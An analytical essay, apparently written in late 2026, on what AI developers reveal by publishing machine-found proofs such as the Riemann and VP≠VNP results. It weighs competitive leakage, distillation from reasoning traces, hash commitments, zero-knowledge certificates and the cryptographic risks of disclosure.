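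Anthropic's share price looks like a more direct test, because the company went public on 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, reports that by the following Tuesday the shares had fallen as low as $76, below their offering price of $83, before recovering to just above $79. Marcus asked why the proof wasn't rescuing the market. He wrote that the news came just after trading closed on Friday, but Aaronson posted about it at around 1.30 pm New York time, while the market was still open.

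The fall is not evidence that investors thought the proof worthless. Tangermann mentions a scandal around Huang, fears of an AI bubble and a possible slowdown in data-centre construction. One fund manager thought the shares had been overpriced at the start. The shares had traded for only a day before the announcement, so nobody can say how the price would have moved without it.

Even a test that isolated the theorem's effect on the share price would reveal little about general AI. Investors buy shares for future profits, and a theorem about prime numbers earns almost nothing by itself. They might have been as astonished as Tao and still seen no reason to pay more, because they doubted that the skill would carry over to work customers pay for or expected competitors to have it soon. OpenAI's release of hundreds of proofs six weeks earlier had already made the second possibility a serious one.

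## What a published proof gives away

How soon competitors can match a result depends partly on what the developer reveals by publishing it. A rival could learn any of four things:

- the mathematical ideas, which a readable proof discloses in full
- how the developer used the model, including the prompts, the number of agents and the computing time
- how the developer trained the model
- the bare fact that the problem can be solved

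A published proof contains only the mathematical ideas. The announcement alone shows that the problem can be solved. Information about how the model was used or trained has to come from what the developer chooses to disclose, or from leaks.

### From the October release to the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of one company's mathematics helping another. Mowshowitz reports that the timeline in Alpöge's letter starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the proof of the generalised hypothesis. The Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's argument for function fields, so OpenAI's result was probably close to one of the proof's central ideas. OpenAI's announcement had made that idea available to everyone, including the company with the best chance of using it.

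The timeline doesn't show how much Anthropic needed the idea. Claude had been working on the zeros of the zeta function since at least August, and Anthropic published a list of abandoned routes. One entry is about a "theta tower", with the verdict "no escape", and another is about Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. The November proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, and Maier lists Iwasawa theory among its ingredients. This overlap suggests that Claude had some of the right tools in August but couldn't yet make them work, though the shared names don't establish that the ideas were the same. OpenAI's result may have supplied the missing step, or Alpöge and a stronger model may have found it themselves.

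Academics also learned quickly from the October papers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had unpacked the proof about the 7/8 strip within two weeks. The proof contained no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of its techniques came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among those studying it. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the same release cited the result, and they linked to a follow-up paper from outside the release.

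### Proofs that only a computer can read

A developer that publishes only Lean code gives away less, at least at first. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of the Riemann announcement, lists three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". A readable proof that the Euler equations can break down without an external force comes first, and the Riemann proof comes last. Alpöge writes that he hasn't mastered large parts of the Riemann argument, so he could not have explained all of it even if he had wanted to.

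Outsiders started extracting the ideas at once. Rubinstein posted the first version of the working guide the day after the announcement. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems. It was about 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and six kernels accepted it.

Rubinstein's guide is better evidence of what a rival could do, because Sernau's group may have had help from unpublished material. The guide is still incomplete, but a company with thousands of agents could work much faster than one professor with three chatbots. People may need years to understand the ideas, as Aaronson estimates, but a rival's model might need only weeks to extract enough of them to prove something else.

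Length offers little protection either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

A paper and its Lean code can also disclose different arguments. Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A rival could learn from both proofs but would have to study each separately.

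### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP are different. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, puts the gap between them at about four hours. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* table grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson gives the two lower bounds, where *c* is a positive constant that may differ between them:

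- Anthropic: e^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), which equals *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))
- OpenAI: e^(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4)), which equals *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/4))

In both bounds the exponent of *n* grows with *n*, whereas in a polynomial it is fixed. Anthropic's exponent grows faster, so its result is stronger. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method uses.

The different bounds are evidence against simple copying, because a company that had copied Anthropic's proof would have had little reason to publish a weaker result. Four hours would also have been very little time to produce a proof. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI took 17 hours just to write and check the Lean proof. So OpenAI had probably finished its proof, or nearly finished, before Anthropic published.

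But the two proofs are alike in some ways. Aaronson, who stressed that he understood little of them so far, thought both start with some kind of compression and then use diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 also reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps. Readers can't tell from the proofs whether the similarity came from the same earlier papers, including OpenAI's own August result on the permanent, from a leak, or from there being only one natural way to attack the problem.

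Publishing on the same day also doesn't mean that the companies found their proofs on the same day. A company can hold a finished proof for weeks while it improves the bound or checks the citations, then publish it quickly when a competitor publishes. But the episode does show that secrecy might have gained little time. If Anthropic had kept its proof to itself, OpenAI would probably have published one very soon anyway.

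### How a rumour can help

A rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. The rumour was at best exaggerated, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet solved even one.

An exaggerated rumour can be as effective as a true one in changing how much a company is willing to spend. Suppose a company thinks a $5 million effort has a 2% chance of solving a problem. It would expect to spend $250 million per success. If a rumour raises its estimate to 25%, that figure falls to $20 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rival can gain a lot without learning any of the mathematical ideas.

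The Navier–Stokes case isn't a clean test of this, because OpenAI said it started partly because of a "step change in performance" of its internal model. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster also alleged that the company knew which method the pair were using, but OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Claude Fable's five solutions to OpenAI's August problems are a cleaner test, because Fable had no internet access and couldn't see OpenAI's proofs. But Alpöge had the advantage of knowing which ten problems to try. That advantage would be larger for the October release, in which OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems. A rival that saw only a list of those 234 could skip the other 94%.

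News of a result, even without the proof, can also contain a mathematical hint. Anyone who hears that an AI has disproved the unit distance conjecture knows to look for a counterexample, which was the first hint in Gowers's list. The news about the Riemann hypothesis was less informative, because nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis and every company already wanted to prove it.

Willison compared the Navier–Stokes episode to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had recently pointed out that a rumour of a software bug can now be enough, because someone who hears that a flaw exists can set agents to look for it. Companies also struggle to keep such facts secret. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes clues that came before recent announcements, including vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they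 had seen the findings.

### What developers disclosed about their models

Developers have been much more generous with the mathematics than with how they got it:

| Release | Mathematics | How the developer used the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unit distance, May | Readable proof and companion paper | Abridged written reasoning, success rates with different amounts of computing |
| OpenAI, ten results, August | Manuscripts and Lean proofs | Model-written accounts of how the proofs came together, cost of tokens |
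| Anthropic, zeros of the zeta function, August | Readable paper and Lean proof | Transcript of one subagent without its thinking, list of abandoned routes |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September | Written proof and Lean proof | Number of agents, messages and tokens |
| OpenAI, October | 722 papers, many with Lean code | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, average computing |
| Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean code without comments | Alpöge's four-page letter |

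For August, OpenAI kept the reasoning private and had a model write a reconstruction from it. The reconstruction may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it against the original. It may also make the search look smoother than it was.

A rival can learn from the Navier–Stokes figures roughly what scale of effort worked. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or one for about every 48,000 tokens they produced, so they apparently did far more work between messages than in them. This would help a rival plan a similar system, but the rival would still have to work out how to divide the problem and which findings the agents should share.

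Anthropic's August material has the most detail about a single agent. *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces three and a half hours of work by a Claude subagent, with 54 messages and 53 tool calls. Another instance of Claude had given it an idea to develop. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The transcript leaves out the thinking between these steps, so readers can see the change of direction but not all of the reasoning behind it.

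The paper that followed, which names Claude (2026) as its author, has an appendix on the discovery and says that a staff member, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. The list of abandoned routes may be more useful to a competitor than either document, since finished proofs almost never mention what failed. A competitor could save money by avoiding those routes, or try them again with a stronger model, which the later success of theta lifts suggests might be worthwhile.

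None of these releases describes the model's training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. OpenAI said in May that it had not trained its model specifically for mathematics, which rules out one approach but leaves many others. A reader can't infer the training from a proof either, since Anthropic and OpenAI produced similar proofs of VP ≠ VNP without sharing their training methods.

### Distillation from written reasoning

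Developers have a commercial reason to guard the full reasoning more closely than the proof. A rival could use it for distillation, which in its usual form works like this:

1. Give a strong model a large number of problems and record its written reasoning and answers.
2. Throw away the attempts that fail a check.
3. Train another model to predict the recorded text, one token at a time, so that it learns to reason in a similar way.

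DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how effective imitating a stronger model can be. The company trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Imitation also took far less computing, but it can damage a model's other skills, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

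A finished proof is less useful for a model to imitate than the reasoning behind it. It leaves out the failed attempts, the checks and the reasons for changing direction, which a model needs to learn to find new proofs. The unit distance proof takes a few pages and goes straight to number fields, but the model's reasoning covered many other ideas first.

The full reasoning behind the October release would have been a large training set. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or 0.4 to 7 billion for all 372 results. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they came to about 4 billion. The October reasoning would be less varied because it would cover far fewer problems, but all of it would be about research-level mathematics. OpenAI's ten summaries are much too short for distillation. Leech and colleagues object to the company calling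 them "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of what the model did.

When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the model's raw reasoning. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. That is a reason to avoid pressuring the model to make its reasoning look good, but it is not a reason to withhold the reasoning from researchers.

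### Proofs and Lean code as training data

Published proofs can still help train a rival's model, mostly as a source of problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A theorem stated in Lean is a precise problem, Lean can check any attempted proof, and the existing proof guarantees that the problem can be solved.

Maier reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the Riemann code. A rival could remove the proofs and train its model to find them again. For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. But the count exaggerates the code's value. Many of the lemmas are probably trivial or nearly identical, and no comments explain what they are for. A model that imitated the original proofs might also learn to write bloated ones. Sernau's shorter version is probably better training material, and the two versions together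 contain examples of how to simplify a long argument.

The code is also useful without training a model on it. Once Lean has checked a lemma, anyone can use it in a new proof, just as the Riemann proof uses Mathlib. This helps all developers equally, and it also helps mathematicians who have no model of their own.

The October papers are easier for people to read, but 722 papers add very little to the mathematical literature that models already learn from. Their main value is their recent ideas on important problems. A company that trains its next model on them may then solve a related problem without anyone knowing how much the solution relied on a competitor's work. Publication therefore makes later demonstrations slightly harder to interpret, even when the new proof is correct.

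### Mathematicians' requests and developers' secrecy

Mathematicians want more than companies have been willing to give. AGMAI asks for prompts, a summary of the reasoning and an end to testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Some of these requests would require developers to give up much more than others.

Prompts seem the easiest to publish. A rival learns almost nothing from a generic prompt, such as the one Alpöge used for the August problems. When a prompt contains mathematical hints or elaborate instructions, outsiders need to see it to judge how much of the work was the model's own. A company may fairly object that it spent a lot of money learning which instructions work, but this means the instructions matter, so readers should give the model less credit until the company publishes them.

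AGMAI asks only for a summary, not the full reasoning, so a company could comply without giving a competitor billions of tokens to imitate. OpenAI has provided ten summaries for 372 results, which suggests that something besides distillation is keeping it from providing more, perhaps just the work of preparing them.

Access to the model is much harder to grant. A rival could pose as a researcher and collect thousands of answers, which would be far more useful for distillation than a few published transcripts. Access could also expose abilities unrelated to mathematics, such as Astra's skill at hacking, because a company can't give mathematicians only the part of a model that proves theorems. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model behind that month's results "responsibly". That would eventually meet the request, but mathematicians would still be unable to test the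 claims when they first appear.

These are good reasons for delay, but outsiders lose just as much by it. A company that keeps its model, prompts and reasoning private can still prove a theorem beyond doubt, but it can't expect people to be as confident in its account of how the model found the proof.

### When the result itself is dangerous

For most theorems, the only harm in publishing is that a competitor may benefit. Cryptography is different because encryption often relies on nobody knowing a fast way to solve some mathematical problem. A proof that a fast method exists can weaken people's security, and if the proof includes the method, attackers may be able to use it to break the encryption.

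*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an example from the end of November. Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Lattice problems underlie some of the main forms of encryption that people were adopting to protect against future quantum computers.

The algorithm is far from practical. According to Quanta Magazine, it would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the algorithm would not threaten today's encryption. The algorithm still matters to the people who choose encryption standards, because an impractical attack can lead to a better one.

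Anthropic briefed many cryptographers before publication. This was sensible because it gave people who maintain security systems time to prepare, but each briefing created another possible leak. One of those briefed, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a short code calculated from the text that he could later use to prove he had known the title. Michael DeBono then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess plausible titles until one produced the same code.

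In this case the secrecy caused more alarm than the theorem did. People online speculated that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly, which would have broken much of the encryption in everyday use. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, complained that the company had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

The choice would be much harder with a practical attack on encryption. Publishing the method could help criminals exploit vulnerable systems during the years it takes to replace encryption across the internet. Announcing only that an attack exists would give defenders a reason to hurry, but it would also encourage other people with capable models to search for it. They might find it quickly, since OpenAI needed less than a week after the Navier–Stokes rumour.

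## Showing an ability while keeping the method secret

In early 1535 two Italian teachers of arithmetic, Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior, each set the other thirty problems. In Tartaglia's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, they left the sealed problems with a notary and had forty or fifty days to answer. All of Fior's problems led to cubic equations of the form *x*³ + *px* = *q*, which no general rule could solve, according to a well-known treatise. Fior's teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, had found a rule but never published it. Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* reports that Tartaglia found the rule for himself eight days before the deadline and then solved all thirty problems within two hours. Fior couldn't solve the problems Tartaglia had set him.

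Dal Ferro had good reason to keep his method secret. According to MacTutor, a university teacher's salary and reappointment depended on how he did in public contests like this one. A method his rivals didn't know would give him an advantage.

The contest was convincing because Tartaglia's rival, Fior, chose the thirty equations that Tartaglia solved, so Tartaglia could not have started from the answers. Someone who sets his own problems can pick *x* = 2, work out that *x*³ + 3*x* = 14, and then pretend to solve the equation.

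His answers could still have given the method away. Fior's first problem asked for a number that makes six when added to its own cube root. If *x* is the cube root, then *x*³ + *x* = 6, and the exact solution is

*x* = ∛(√(9 + 1/27) + 3) − ∛(√(9 + 1/27) − 3)

A good mathematician who noticed that 3 is half of 6 and 9 is the square of 3 could guess much of the rule. The rounded value, 1.634, reveals almost nothing about the rule, but anyone can find that value by trial and error. Tartaglia risked little by giving Fior exact answers, because Fior already knew the rule. But when the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano asked for the solved problems in 1539, Tartaglia refused because a single solution would reveal the rule. He shared the rule a few months later, after Cardano swore never to publish it, but Cardano published it in 1545.

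The contest also tested breadth. Tartaglia's thirty problems were all of different kinds, and Fior's one excellent method didn't help him solve them. An outsider who wants to know whether an AI model is general should likewise set many different kinds of tasks, most of them outside mathematics.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A developer can prove that it had a solution by a certain date without publishing the solution then. It runs a file containing the solution through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and publishes the code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. When the developer releases the file months later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

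Publishing a hash of the solution takes very little effort and hides the whole solution, provided that nobody can guess the text. The hashed title of Anthropic's cryptography paper was guessable. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this. But until the developer releases the file, readers can't tell from the hash whether the file contains a proof.

Fingerprints would be most useful in disputes about timing. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each posted one when they finished their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, we would know who finished first and how long each company waited to publish.

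Fingerprints could also make failures harder to hide. A developer could post the fingerprint of its complete list of problems before the model tries any of them, then publish the list with the results. Competitors would learn nothing in the meantime, and the developer couldn't omit the failures afterwards. Posting fingerprints of proofs alone wouldn't prevent such omissions, because a developer can post fingerprints of a hundred doubtful proofs and later reveal only the one that turned out to be correct.

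### Solving problems that outsiders set

First Proof's questions, with their encrypted answers and time limits, are the closest modern equivalent of the 1535 contest. Solving them is good evidence of ability, but entrants have to show their proofs to the markers. A developer that wants to keep its method secret would prefer problems whose answers reveal little about how it found them.

Epoch AI gives factoring as an example. Experts believe that nobody can factor certain very large numbers quickly without a mathematical breakthrough. If a developer factored several such numbers chosen by outsiders, the outsiders could check the factors by multiplying them together. They would have to conclude that the developer had a new method, but they wouldn't learn what it was. Epoch accepts this kind of numerical evidence for some of its open problems, although the evidence doesn't prove that the method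 always works. Relying on such evidence limits which problems can be used. Epoch acknowledges that its list favours questions whose answer is a concrete object, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at those.

A proof usually contains the main idea behind it, so a developer who wants to keep that idea secret has to hide the proof. Software can still check it privately. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test on Erdős problems, the model worked in a sealed environment with no network access. Only its Lean file went to a second sealed environment, where a program called Comparator checked that the file proved the right statement using only permitted axioms. An organiser could use the same arrangement and announce only whether the proof passed.

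The public would then have to trust the organiser. If the developer ran the model on its own computers, the public would also have to trust that no mathematician helped. A short deadline would limit such help but couldn't rule it out, since a team of experts can do a lot in 24 hours.

### Giving an evaluator private access

An independent evaluator with access to an unreleased model can learn much more than a published proof reveals. The evaluator can choose the problems, write the prompts, count the failures, and test the model on work unrelated to mathematics, which is the only one of these steps that tests general capability directly.

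A confidential evaluation keeps the method from the public and from competitors, but the evaluator may still see it, and anyone with access could leak it. The evaluator may also depend on the developer's goodwill for future access, or need its permission to publish, which makes a favourable report less convincing.

Readers also need to know which model the evaluator tested. A developer could later change the model, deliberately or not, so that the results no longer applied. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, and describes doing so as technically feasible with current methods.

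### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that one knows something without revealing it. Bernstein and Gregory (2026), in *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs*, explain the standard example, which is about colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points match. Suppose Alice knows such a colouring and wants to convince Bob:

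1. Alice randomly swaps the colours around, for instance turning all the reds blue and all the blues green. She puts the colour of each point in a locked box and gives Bob the boxes.
2. Bob picks one link, and Alice unlocks the two boxes at its ends. The colours must differ.
3. They start again with new boxes and a new random swap.

Bob learns nothing about the colouring, because each time he sees only two different colours picked at random. But if Alice were bluffing, at least one link would have matching colours. In a network with ten links, Bob would have at least a one in ten chance of catching her in each round. After 100 rounds, her chance of escaping detection would be at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

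Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, in *zkPi*, presented the first practical system of this kind for Lean in 2024. It proves that someone has a valid Lean proof of a public theorem:

1. Lean translates the theorem into an exact specification and the proof into an expression. The proof is valid if the expression meets the specification.
2. zkPi simplifies the expression and writes out every small inference needed to confirm that it does. For the theorem that "A and B" means the same as "B and A", there are 300 inferences.
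3. It describes these inferences as numbers that must satisfy a very large system of equations. Apart from a negligible chance of error, they can do so only if every inference follows the rules.
4. A cryptographic program uses the numbers to produce a certificate of 240 bytes. As far as anyone knows, making a valid certificate without such numbers is infeasible.
5. Anyone can check the certificate against the theorem without seeing the numbers.

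The same short certificate works for everyone, so nobody has to exchange boxes. Laufer and colleagues point out that it would have fitted in the margin that Fermat said was too small for his proof.

The certificate reveals only the theorem, the axioms, an upper limit on the number of inferences, and any inductive definitions in the proof. An inductive definition builds objects in steps, as repeatedly adding one builds the whole numbers from zero. These definitions are usually public already, but if the main idea of a research proof were a new object defined this way, the certificate would reveal part of that idea.

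### Proofs with millions of lines

Most proofs in the news are far too long for zkPi. Laufer and colleagues tested it on 2,000 theorems, half from Lean's standard library and half from Mathlib. It handled 57.9% of the standard-library theorems but only 14.1% of the Mathlib ones. More than half of the Mathlib theorems needed more than the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory, and about a fifth used a feature of Lean that zkPi doesn't support.

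The largest example in the paper, about a sorting program, needed 48.6 million equations and took 49 minutes. Each inference adds about 1,638 equations. If each of the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof took only one inference, the proof would need about 28.5 billion equations, nearly 600 times as many, and would take about 20 days at the same speed. Real lines of Lean take many more inferences. At 100 per line, the proof would take five and a half years and an enormous amount of memory. Sernau's 76,000-line version would take about nine days at the same speed and 100 inferences per line, so shortening a proof first could save a lot of time.

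In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a more flexible approach. They ran nanoda, an existing checker for the whole of Lean, inside a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof of whatever computation it performs. For a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*, which Lean checks in 2.6 milliseconds, producing the zero-knowledge proof took 16 minutes. About 14 of those minutes went on a final step that takes the same time for any proof. The rest took about two minutes, 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check.

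Sutherland found that nanoda normally takes about 28 minutes to check the full Riemann proof. If the work slowed down by the same factor, it would take nearly two and a half years. This estimate is crude because the tests used different computers and Wang and colleagues tried only tiny proofs. But a developer that could divide the work among a thousand machines might finish in about a day. Cost may soon stop being the main obstacle for a company that spends millions of dollars on one problem.

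### Google's secret circuits

On 31 March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to vouch for an unpublished result. Its researchers had designed more efficient circuits, or sequences of operations, with which a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, a form of encryption that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that they wanted to let outsiders verify the threat without giving attackers instructions.

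Google tested each hidden circuit in secret, using a public program. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. The zero-knowledge proof established that the program had accepted a circuit within the stated limits.

Less than three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described bugs in that program. The security company had used them to make a false proof that a circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations, and the proof passed Google's check. The cryptography worked, but it certified the output of a faulty checker. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its own result.

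A hidden Lean proof would carry the same risk, since even Lean's main kernel had a bug this summer, as Xena notes. Volunteers could run any checker on the public Riemann proof, and Breitner counts 36 that people have built. With a hidden proof, outsiders would have to rely on the checkers the developer had used. The developer could make a separate certificate for each of several checkers, but that would take several times the work.

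Google's secret lasted two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who found the improvement, describes how the French researcher André Schrottenloher worked out similar circuits from Google's earlier papers. According to PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), Schrottenloher's circuits needed about 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than Google's, but slightly more quantum bits. Gidney had expected something like this because announcing a secret solution, like a rumour of one, can help other researchers find it. He also worried that criminals could learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

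That is a strong argument against relying on secrecy for years, but it is weaker when a company wants only a few weeks' lead over a competitor, because two months is a long time in AI. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that some experts wondered whether companies would make such proofs the norm. If they did, other mathematicians could believe the theorems but couldn't learn from the proofs.

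### Proving that a model did the work

People designed Google's circuits, and the zero-knowledge proof would have looked no different if an AI had. Fingerprints and zkPi certificates can likewise establish that a developer has a solution, but not who found it, how much help a model had, or what else the model can do.

A newer kind of zero-knowledge proof could supply part of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a developer publish a commitment to a model, much like a fingerprint, and later prove that a particular reply came from that model. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,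 its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model, and the published figures are for requests of 1,024 tokens.

If the lower multiple held for longer work, certifying an October result that cost $100 to $1,000 would cost roughly $7,000 to $72,000, and certifying the Navier–Stokes effort would cost hundreds of millions. These figures could be much too low, because research proofs take far more than 1,024 tokens.

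The developer would also have to publish the prompt, because a hidden prompt could contain the whole proof. It would have to commit to the model before outsiders chose the problem; otherwise it could train the model on a solution first. If the model could search the internet or exchange messages with other agents, outsiders would need to know what information the model had received. The developer could then prove that the model had solved the problem from the published prompt, while keeping the model's parameters secret. Outsiders would still need to see the model's failures to judge how reliable it was, and its results on very different tasks to judge how general it was.

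### Who decides when the public finds out

Mathematical demonstrations are among the few signs outsiders get of what unreleased models can do, so they matter to more people than mathematicians. OpenAI's August results gave the public about five weeks' notice of Astra. A government or hospital could have used that time to prepare for a model with new abilities, such as skill at hacking, although it could not have learned from a proof which abilities to expect.

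But developers decide when to give such notice. Torres quotes Alpöge as saying that the timing of the Riemann announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. A company might publish early to attract investors, or stay silent to protect a lead or avoid attention from regulators. So while a demonstration is evidence that a model has at least the ability shown, the lack of one is very weak evidence that no model has it.

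AGMAI has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. This would be fairer to mathematicians, but if companies complied by keeping their models away from mathematics until release, the public would lose one of its few early signs of progress. Regular private access for independent evaluators would be a better source of warning, provided they could publish their main findings whether or not the company had something it wanted to announce.
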